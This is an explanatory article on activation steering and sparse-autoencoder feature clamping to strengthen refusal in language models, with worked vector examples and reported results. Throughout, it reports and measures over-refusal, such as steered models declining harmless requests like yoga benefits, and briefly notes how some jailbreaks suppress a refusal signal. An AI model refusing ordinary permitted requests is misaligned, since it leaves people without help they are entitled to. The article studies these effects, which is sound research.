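# Activation steering to strengthen refusal in language models, and its cost to knowledge and reasoning

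## What activation steering is and why it is used for refusal

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are set in training, stay the same. Researchers have used the method to shift a model's tone, topic, honesty and readiness to refuse harmful requests. Chat models already refuse most blatantly harmful requests, but users can still get some past them by disguising the wording or holding a long conversation. Steering might strengthen refusal without further training. But in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering a small Microsoft model towards refusal also made it worse at general knowledge and school mathematics, on questions with no apparent link to harm.

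### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how the layers work together. Each layer reads from the token's running vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. The paper calls this vector the residual stream, and at any point it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added. The attention part of each layer copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. The rest of the layer, a block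 of artificial neurons, handles each token by itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because each layer adds its output to it. An experimenter can add a vector in the same way, and later layers will process it like anything else in the stream. The added vector also tends to persist, since, according to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it.

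The residual stream has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. None of these coordinates has a natural meaning, because one could rotate the coordinate system, and the weights with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Refusal is therefore more likely to correspond to a direction that spans many coordinates than to a single coordinate.

### A behaviour as a direction

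If an activation had only two numbers, we could plot it as a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose we ran a few hundred requests through the model and plotted a dot for each, red for harmful and blue for harmless. The dots would scatter from left to right for reasons such as topic or length, but the red dots as a group would sit higher than the blue ones. An arrow from the middle of the blue group to the middle of the red group is a direction. Steering moves a dot some distance along this arrow, and the remaining layers continue the computation from the new position.

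A harmful request in innocent wording might produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, so the model answers it. Adding a steering vector moves these activations to where the model refuses. But the same vector also shifts the activations of harmless requests, and the model now refuses some that were already close to being refused. If the vector doesn't point exactly in the direction of refusal, it also changes something besides refusal.

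Activation steering draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts, from sentiment to truthfulness, as directions in the space of activations. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare steering with other ways of adapting a model and rely on a weaker version of the hypothesis. They assume only that concepts are approximately linear, enough for steering to have a predictable effect, and they warn that even this may fail for some concepts, layers or models. They add that changing a behaviour this way doesn't prove that anyone has understood the reasoning behind it. The weaker version is enough for someone who wants more reliable refusals, but every direction has to be tested by experiment.

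### How chat models learn to refuse, and how it goes wrong

After its first training on a huge body of text, a model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on example conversations. Most of these show helpful answers, but some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns to imitate both. A small share of refusals is enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals made up roughly 5% of the examples. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the better ones.

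OpenAI long trained its models this way to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the request written in neutral engineering language and refused the one that sounded worse. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a refusal scores higher if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. Some steering research has moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without moving the refusal boundary. The main refusal-steering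 experiments of 2024, however, score each answer as a refusal or not.

On that simpler view, there are three possible outcomes besides a helpful answer to a harmless request. A correct refusal turns down a harmful request. Harmful compliance is a coherent answer that does what a harmful request asks; gibberish doesn't count because it helps nobody. Over-refusal turns down a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of asking how to shoot someone and asking where to shoot a good photo.

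Over-refusal seems to come from the refusal training itself. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Most of its wording is innocent ("can you help me", "create a video"), but they argue that training links all of it to refusal. To test this, they removed the harmful part from harmful training requests. A Llama 3 model with its safeguards already removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when ordinary questions with helpful answers carried four fifths of the training weight. The 71% fell to 45% when the requests were reworded to resemble the originals only loosely. Kim and Kim also attribute over-refusal to surface cues, and report that training on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statements,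 reduces false refusals at a comparable level of safety.

Refusal and harm need separate scores. If a model declines to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), its reply contains nothing harmful, so a detector of harmful text will not flag it. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses that example to argue for labelling refusal independently. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also counts partial refusals, for example when a model first objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to do it. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* and partly refused another 21.6%, so its refusal rate is 38% or 59.6% depending on whether partial refusals are included.

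### The tests that recur

O'Brien and colleagues used all five of these, and most of them come back in other studies:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 school, university and professional subjects, as a measure of broad knowledge.
- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words, each of which takes several steps to solve.
- TruthfulQA: questions to which a popular misconception supplies a tempting false answer.
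- XSTest: 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, with 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts ("kill a person" beside "kill a Python process").
- WildGuard: a labelled collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them in disguise, and also a classifier trained on that collection.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal test sets close to saturated, which leaves them little room to show a difference. They have more room with older and smaller models. Phi-3 Mini, the Microsoft model that O'Brien and colleagues steered, refused 21.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before steering.

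### The alternatives

Other ways to strengthen refusal include training the model further, writing a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), and filtering the model's inputs or outputs.

Further training is the usual choice when the change should be permanent and apply everywhere. It needs data, computing power and time, is hard to undo, and can have side effects. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 variant on refusals plus some 22,000 ordinary instructions, and it then refused 96% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They counted refusals by keyword, which is crude, but the unmodified model scored zero on the same count. With 248 harmless examples built from the innocent parts of the harmful requests, the figure fell to 1%, but the rate of successful attacks on one test of harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8%.

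A system prompt is easy to add and delete, but its effect is uneven. Röttger and colleagues found that a safety prompt raised full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6% in a small Mistral model. O'Brien and colleagues tried a prompt that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before answering. Refusals of WildGuard's unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 70%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 22% to 55%. The MMLU score fell by less than a point, and the GSM8K score rose by one. So a few lines of text can increase refusal somewhat with almost no loss of knowledge but much more over-refusal, and steering has to be compared with that baseline.

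Filters block text entering or leaving a model without changing the model itself. Rao and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier as a filter and cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%, and they reported no increase in refusals of harmless requests. These results make filters a strong alternative to steering. O'Brien and colleagues correctly object that neither filters nor training against known attacks can stop every attack, but nobody has shown that steering can either.

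Steering's main advantage is that it is easy to control. It requires no retraining, an operator can switch it on or off or set its strength for each request, and removing it restores the original model exactly. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) report that steering adds almost no computation. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, mostly matters of personality and style, and found that the intended trait grows with the strength setting, or steering coefficient, up to a point and then fades.

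In their survey, Wehner and colleagues also list low impact on the model's abilities as an advantage of steering. The losses on Phi-3 Mini are reason to doubt that steering for refusal generally has a low impact.

Steering requires access to the model's internals. The operator has to run the model, or at least the software around it, to read and change activations during the computation. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public. A customer who uses a model through a chat window can write instructions and filter replies, but cannot read or change the residual stream.

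### Dense and sparse interventions

Dense steering uses one direction that involves most of the vector's coordinates. An experimenter usually finds it by running the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and taking the difference between the average activations. During use, the software adds some multiple of that difference to the residual stream. This method takes little compute and needs few examples, but the difference also includes anything else that separates the two sets.

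Sparse steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, and a few relate to refusal. The experimenter picks one of these and clamps it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value. This is meant to steer the model more precisely than a dense direction does. It takes more work to set up because someone has to train the dictionary first, and Ostermann and colleagues rate this family of methods lower because of the computing and data it needs.

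### Where the method came from

The idea is older than chat models. In 2013 researchers found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies, and a few years later others made image generators add a smile to a face by shifting an internal vector. In 2017 a team at OpenAI found a single unit in a text model that tracked the sentiment of product reviews, and could make the model's output positive or negative by fixing the unit's value.

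The modern form of activation steering dates from 2023. That August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only a pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result while the model was writing, which made otherwise hostile text affectionate. With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of one model's completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it. They also reported that steering preserved general knowledge. However, when they used the method to make Meta's OPT model less toxic, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 while their measure of awkward text rose from 8.9 to 13.8, an early hint that steering can make a model's writing worse.

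In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues expanded this into a research programme in *Representation Engineering*. They aimed to read concepts such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking from a model's activations and then control them. They raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18 percentage points by making models more honest, which shows that intervening on a model's internals can improve test scores as well as lower them.

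Researchers began to target refusal specifically in 2024. In June, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported one such direction in each of 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and showed that adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. In November, O'Brien and colleagues published the sparse version, which did not use labelled pairs of contrasting prompts. They found its refusal features in the model's response to a single harmful request.

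## Building a refusal vector and adding it to the model

Most researchers who steer refusal with a dense vector build it much as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024. They subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, choose a layer by testing on held-out prompts, and add the vector to that layer's activations while the model runs. The new activation is h' = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is a vector of length 1 that points from harmless towards harmful, and the steering coefficient α sets how far to move.

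The formula doesn't specify which prompts, token, or layer to use, or how large α should be. These choices determine what the vector contains besides refusal, and so what else it changes.

### The prompts

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the averages, and another 32 of each to choose between candidate vectors. The harmful prompts came from public test collections and asked for things like a phishing scam or a computer virus. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. None of these prompts appeared in the later tests. Other studies use similar numbers, so getting enough data is rarely a problem.

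The bigger problem is that the two sets differ in more than harmfulness, and any consistent difference, such as topic or phrasing, also ends up in the vector. For example, a request for a virus that destroys data has little in common with a request to analyse the syntax of "John loves to swim".

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner contrast, pairing each prompt that should trigger a refusal with a control on the same topic and in nearly the same wording. For example, one template asks how to find the phone number of some target, and only the target changes from sensitive to innocuous. They kept a prompt only if all six of their models refused it and answered its control. The 213 groups left after this heavy filtering are tidier than real requests.

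Researchers can also build the vector by contrasting answers instead of requests. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) paired the same harmless question with a refusing answer and with a helpful one. Because the topic is identical in both cases, the vector captures what a refusal sounds like but not what should trigger one. The answer format also matters. In earlier work cited by Arditi and colleagues, a vector built from multiple-choice answers changed refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in longer written replies.

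### The token

Each token has its own activation, so researchers have to choose which to record. Arditi and colleagues recorded activations at the few marker tokens that chat software adds after the user's text to end the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens come just before the model's answer, and attention layers can copy information from the whole request into their activations.

The best marker to record at varies between models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same method on three small models and found a different position for each. Recording at the last word of the request, before the markers, gives a vector with a different meaning, as a later experiment on harmfulness shows.

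### A worked example

Suppose activations had only three coordinates, and that we recorded two prompts of each kind:

- Harmful: (4, 5, 1) and (2, 7, 3), with average (3, 6, 2).
- Harmless: (1, 5, 1) and (3, 3, −1), with average (2, 4, 0).

The difference between the averages is r = (1, 2, 2). Its length is √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3. Dividing r by 3 gives the unit vector v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

A harmful request in innocent wording might have activation h = (3, 6, −2), which has length 7. We find its position along v by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, which gives 3.67. This is close to the harmless average of 3.33 and well below the harmful average of 6.33, so the rest of the network processes the request as harmless. Steering with α = 3 moves the activation to h' = (4, 8, 0), whose position along v is 6.67, just past the harmful average.

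The relative perturbation is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. Here, moving the activation along one direction gives a relative perturbation of 3/7, or about 0.43.

Steering adds the same vector to the activations of harmless requests. A typical harmless activation moves from (2, 4, 0) to (3, 6, 2), which is the harmful average, so the model will probably refuse the request. The relative perturbation is also higher, at 0.67, because the original activation was shorter.

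### Choosing the layer

Each combination of layer and marker token gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five markers has 160. Generating full answers with each would be slow, so Arditi and colleagues estimated refusal from the probabilities of the answer's first token. Each model starts its refusals in a few standard ways, such as "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of the tokens that open these phrases to get a total, P, and computed log(P / (1 − P)). A score above zero means the model is more likely than not to begin with one of those tokens.

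A candidate vector had to pass three checks. Adding it had to push the average score on harmless prompts above zero. Intervening on it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. It also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might force the word "I" without affecting anything that could be called a decision to refuse. The final vector was the passing candidate on which refusal depended most. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

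This procedure is better suited to showing that such a direction exists, which was their purpose, than to making a model safer. They ran the second check and the final ranking with the direction removed rather than added, so neither provides much evidence about the side effects of adding it. Their measurements of how well the models predicted text suggest that adding the direction is less precise than removing it. To strengthen refusal, it makes more sense to rank candidates by how much adding them increases refusal of disguised harmful requests, and to penalize them for over-refusals and wrong answers.

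In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) skip the behavioural test. They compute a candidate vector at two points in every layer and pick the one most similar, on average, to all the others. Candidates from layers where harmful and harmless prompts separate well resemble each other, so this rule is sensible, and it takes little compute. But it may not find the most effective vector, and they accept that tuning by hand might do better. Wang and colleagues tried combinations of layer and coefficient on validation prompts and kept the best. This takes more work, but it helps because a good coefficient at one layer can be far too large or too small at another.

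An intervention can also act at several layers. Arditi and colleagues added their vector only at the layer it came from and relied on the residual stream to carry it onward, while Vu and Nguyen intervened throughout the network. Adding the same vector at ten layers can produce a total shift of ten times α unless later layers counteract the additions. A comparison between methods must therefore account for the intervention surface (the set of layers where an intervention acts) as well as the coefficient.

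### Setting the strength

Papers define the coefficient in different ways. Arditi and colleagues added r without normalising it. This is equivalent to α = 3 in the example, and it always moves the harmless average onto the harmful one. Cheng and colleagues do the same and call it a coefficient of 1. A coefficient of 1 in one study can therefore change the activations more than a coefficient of 3 in another.

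Normalising the vector to length 1 solves part of this, since α is then the distance moved. It also helps when combining refusal with another behaviour, because the longest vector dominates a plain sum. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several traits at once, notes that vectors for different traits have different lengths and that which one is longest varies by layer.

But activations also vary in length. Vu and Nguyen show that activations grow much longer from layer to layer, so an α that overwhelms the activations early in the network may have almost no effect near the end. One remedy is to set α = c‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the activation's length, so that the relative perturbation is c for every token. In the example, c = 0.43 would move the short harmless activation by 1.9 instead of 3.

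In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured activation lengths in seven models. At the end of a prompt, the lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more at most layers in Gemma. Adding a vector with a fixed coefficient therefore has a less even effect on Gemma's activations. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt also had an unusual activation length, which matters if the vector is added to every token.

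Researchers usually steer both the prompt tokens and each token the model generates, as Arditi et al. and Cheng et al. do. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes the request. Steering the generated tokens keeps pushing the model toward refusal throughout its answer, which helps if it starts to comply and could still stop. But this also disturbs every step of a long calculation, so it probably reduces accuracy more on mathematics problems than on multiple-choice questions that need only one token.

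### Adding or rotating

Addition turns the activation and also lengthens it, from 7 to 8.94 in the example. A norm-preserving method turns the activation by the same angle but keeps its length at 7, which gives (3.13, 6.26, 0). With either method, the cosine with v, which measures alignment on a scale from −1 to 1, rises from 0.52 to 0.75.

Vu and Nguyen argue for rotation on the grounds that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all rescale an activation to a standard length before each attention or neuron block, so the block receives mostly a direction. Rotation also lets an operator specify an angle, which means the same thing at every layer. However large α is, addition only brings h closer to v, while rotation can continue past it, which may change the kind of response as well as the amount of refusal.

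Aparin and Gaintseva tested this reasoning on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, though not on refusal. A simple classifier recognised the concepts almost as well from activations scaled to equal length as from the originals, but did little better than chance from the lengths alone, so the information is in the direction. However, keeping the length fixed didn't reliably prevent damage to the model. When they gave every token the same strong alignment with the concept, the version that preserved length predicted ordinary text much worse and lost more on MMLU than the version that let activations grow. Making the rotated activations 20% longer improved text prediction by a factor of about 1.8 at the highest strength, and changed the intended effect by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

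They hypothesize that this happens because a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for everything else the model needs to represent. One of their comparisons complicates this explanation, since restoring the length after addition with a fixed coefficient made almost no difference. For moderate steering, the choice between adding the vector and rotating the activation probably matters less than the steering strength. For strong steering, preserving the length exactly is not a safe default.

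### Other ways to find the vector

Difference-in-means has no settings to tune and can be computed in minutes, but it isn't the only way to get a direction.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell harmful activations from harmless ones by weighting their coordinates. The weights form a vector that can be used for steering. But training rewards any weights that separate the two sets, so high accuracy is a poor reason to expect that a probe has found a general refusal direction. Son and colleagues trained some probes on refusals of unsafe requests and others on refusals of questions the model can't know the answer to. On the kind of refusal they were trained on, the probes for unanswerable questions were about 95% accurate, compared with 82 to 86% for the safety probes. When tested on the other kind, the safety probes still reached 80 to 86%, while the probes for unanswerable questions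 fell to between 58 and 63%, not far above chance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which data varies most. Wang and colleagues paired harmful with harmless prompts, subtracted one activation from the other, and applied PCA to the differences. PCA first subtracts the average of these differences, which is the difference-in-means vector, so it can return a different direction. In the worked example, pairing the prompts in the order listed gives the differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 4, 4). Subtracting their average, (1, 2, 2), leaves (2, −2, −2) and (−2, 2, 2). PCA returns the line through these two points, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with v, and doesn't indicate which end of the line means refusal. Singular value decomposition, a related method, doesn't subtract the average, and its direction has a cosine of 0.84 with v.

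The experiments are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues could reliably control safety refusal with all three methods on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average and singular value decomposition worked, but PCA did not. The subtraction seems the most likely cause, though they don't say so.

The most promising alternative is to train the vector. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) start from a random direction and improve it step by step, without changing the model's weights. Part of the training objective rewards control over refusal, for example by making the model refuse harmless requests when the vector is added. Another part penalises changes to the model's ordinary answers, which makes this a constrained vector.

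To make the comparison fair, they trained the vector at the layer that the difference-in-means vector came from and used the same coefficient. The trained vector was better at inducing refusal. On XSTest, it also made the model refuse more of the unsafe prompts at any given rate of over-refusal. This is stronger evidence that it is useful for strengthening refusal than a higher refusal rate alone, which any vector can produce with a large enough coefficient. The trained vector also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA performance by 40% on average across seven models, but they measured this when removing the direction, so it may not hold when adding it.

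Training a direction takes more effort than computing a difference in means. It needs target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues produced with the difference-in-means vector. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit which directions training can find. Difference-in-means remains a reasonable first attempt and the natural baseline.

### The result on 13 models

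Arditi and colleagues applied their method to chat models from five families, Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added each model's vector while it answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models refused most of these instructions, though they refused almost none without steering. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The models also needed the direction to refuse reliably, since they refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed it.

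It is impressive that the same simple subtraction worked on models that four developers had trained in different ways. The result is less informative about whether steering can make a model safer. Refusing to discuss yoga is over-refusal, and the unsteered models already refused nearly all of the plainly harmful requests in the test, which left little room for improvement. The scoring method was also basic, counting an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", whether or not the text made sense. The researchers describe the work as an existence proof that relies on several heuristics, and they expect that there are better ways to extract the direction.

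### Is one direction enough?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one such direction exists. Later work supports the first reading for ordinary safety refusals and contradicts the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone contains several perpendicular directions and every mixture of them with positive weights. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

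Perpendicular directions could still act through the same mechanism. When the team intervened on one direction, the strength of a perpendicular one often changed in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that could each be changed without affecting the others anywhere in the network, and found several. Each new one controlled refusal less well than the last, which could mean that a model has only a few independent mechanisms or that the search gets harder with each added constraint.

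Wang and colleagues tested how many directions an operator needs by building sets of one, two, three and five. They counted a steered answer as a success only if it was a coherent refusal. For safety refusal, one direction did nearly as well as five on both Llama 3.1 8B and the small Qwen model. This is consistent with the cones, since one good direction can be enough even when many exist.

They got a different result for what they call refusal in general contexts, such as when a system prompt tells the model to refuse every request, including a question about nuclear fusion. Even five directions didn't capture this behaviour. Llama still refused as instructed after they were removed, and removing them from Qwen damaged its text. The directions for safety refusal also had little influence on instructed refusal.

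The failure showed up mainly when the researchers tried to suppress instructed refusal, and on Llama the results of their averaging method levelled off at about three directions. Someone who only wants to add refusals may therefore need fewer directions than the main result suggests. The researchers also built one kind of vector from harmful and harmless requests and the other from refusing and helpful answers, so some of the gap could come from how the vectors were built and not from refusal itself. Still, a vector made from harmful prompts may not help an operator who wants a model to follow a rule such as "decline all legal questions".

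### Refusing for different reasons

A model may also refuse because it doesn't know something. Son and colleagues used their matched prompts to compute one direction for these knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. If we scale each direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part and a remainder, the shared part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39.

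The remainders appear to affect the reason a model gives for refusing. On a matched pair of prompts, adding the remainder from knowledge refusals made the answers focus more on missing information, while adding the one from safety refusals made them focus more on safety. These are sample answers, not a count over many prompts, but the words associated with each direction also support this. Near the end of the network, the shared direction favours "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "sure", while the contrast between the safety and knowledge directions has "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and only later settles on a reason.

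Adding either full direction generally made the models refuse more prompts that they would otherwise have answered. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Because the directions overlap, steering towards safety with a vector built from harmful and harmless requests may also push a model towards saying that it doesn't know, which would lower its score on a knowledge test even if it had the answer.

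### Harmfulness and refusal

Subtracting activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones can produce a vector that represents harmfulness or one that represents refusal, depending on the token at which the activations are taken. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining cases where the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the user's request, activations for accepted harmful requests still resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last marker token before the answer, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. Activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first of these tokens and those for refused requests at the second.

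Vectors from both positions make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm and permitting only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

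The usual vector, taken at the markers, therefore mostly affects the model's response and not its assessment of the request. That is enough to stop a disguised request that the model already represents as harmful. According to Zhao and colleagues, some jailbreaks fit this description because they reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. However, the vector does not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and adding it for both will cause over-refusal.

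The harmfulness signal can serve as a detector instead. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. An operator could use it to decide when to steer. *HARC* (2026), by contrast, fine-tunes the model so that the two directions move together, which loses the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

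### Different vectors, similar pathways

Cheng and colleagues found that different refusal directions mostly work through the same parts of the network. They compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one trained to predict the text of example answers and the other trained on preferences between two kinds of answer. All three acted at the same layer but were far from parallel, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42.

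The researchers treated the network after the steering layer as a set of connections between its attention and neuron blocks. They estimated how much each connection contributes to the steered answer, then kept the steering effect in the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values. For the difference-in-means vector, 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

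In the Gemma and Llama models, the circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. A random set of connections twice the size of the circuit recovered less than 10% of the effect. Vectors that look quite different can therefore act through much the same circuit, which helps explain why several methods of building them work.

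Cheng and colleagues also examined how the vector affects the attention layers, which select earlier tokens to read and copy information from them. Freezing the selection of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only about 9% on average, while freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%. So the vector mostly changes what information is copied and hardly affects which tokens are read. In Gemma, the vector's contribution through one attention head (a unit that does this copying) consistently corresponded to words such as "forbidden", whichever vector they used.

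The team could also set 85 to 96% of a dense vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and preserve most of its effect, provided they chose which coordinates to keep by their influence on the output. The three vectors shared more of the remaining coordinates than chance would predict. The results cover one behaviour at one layer per model, and the circuits describe how steering produces refusal but not how it lowers scores on unrelated questions. Vectors that produce refusal through shared circuits may still have different side effects, because the parts in which they differ also enter the residual stream.

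## Selecting and amplifying sparse features linked to refusal

A difference-in-means vector contains everything that separates its two sets of prompts, and nobody can isolate the refusal part by hand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to isolate it automatically. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model refused almost all the harmful requests in their main test. It also refused most of the harmless ones, and its scores for general knowledge and school mathematics fell by roughly half.

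### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation h and produces a sparse code z, a long list with one number for each feature:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row of weights per feature. The feature's raw score is the dot product of that row with h, plus a fixed offset from b_enc. The function σ then sets most scores to zero, and the remaining values are the strengths of the active features.

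The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here m is the number of features, and dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, its direction in activation space. The reconstructed activation ĥ never quite matches the original activation h, and the difference, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error.

Training makes the squared length of e small while allowing only a few features to be active. The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues trained keeps the 32 highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its dictionary has 24,576 features, eight times the number of coordinates in Phi-3 Mini's residual stream. Another common design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and adds a penalty for every active feature, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

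This training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, without reference to refusal, and people work out afterwards what the features seem to represent. The dictionary may therefore contain several refusal features, or one that mixes refusal with something else. O'Brien and colleagues trained their dictionary for about a week on one Nvidia A100, using two billion tokens of web text, conversations and jailbreak attempts.

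### Clamping a feature

Clamping feature i at a value c takes five steps, which the software repeats for every token:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take the activation h.
2. Encode h to get z, decode z to get ĥ, and store the error e = h − ĥ.
3. Replace zᵢ with c and leave the rest of the code alone.
4. Decode the edited code to get a new reconstruction, ĥ′.
5. Pass ĥ′ + e to the next layer.

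The last step restores whatever the SAE failed to capture. Without it, the model would work from an approximate activation at every token, even with no steering. When O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of that approximation, MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose slightly. The SAE's imperfections therefore did not cause the large losses they reported.

Only one term of the sum changes, so the whole procedure reduces to

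h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

This is the formula for dense steering, with dᵢ as the vector and c − zᵢ as the coefficient. "Sparse" describes the code, and the change to the activation can still involve every coordinate, as with a difference-in-means vector.

The size of the push now depends on the token. Clamping raises the feature from its current value to c, so it moves an activation furthest when the feature is off. If a refusal feature is already fairly strong on a harmful request and absent from an algebra problem, clamping pushes the algebra problem's activations further. O'Brien and colleagues kept their decoder vectors at length 1, so clamping an inactive feature at 12 moves the activation a distance of exactly 12.

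One common variant adds a fixed multiple of dᵢ to the activations at every token. Another multiplies zᵢ by some factor, which changes only the tokens where the feature is active.

### An example with three features

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three features. The encoder uses the decoder vectors as its weights, σ sets negative scores to zero, and b_dec is zero.

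- Chemistry: d₁ = (1, 0), offset −1.
- Question: d₂ = (0, 1), offset −2.
- Refusal: d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), offset −4.

For the activation h = (5, 1), the scores are 5 − 1 = 4 for chemistry, 1 − 2 = −1 for question and 3.8 − 4 = −0.2 for refusal, so the code is z = (4, 0, 0). The decoder returns ĥ = (4, 0), which leaves an error of e = (1, 1).

Clamping the refusal feature at 5 changes the code to (4, 0, 5), and the decoder returns (4, 0) + (3, 4) = (7, 4). Adding the error back gives h′ = (8, 5), which equals h + 5d₃, in agreement with the formula. The change has length 5 and the original activation has length 5.1, so the relative perturbation is 0.98.

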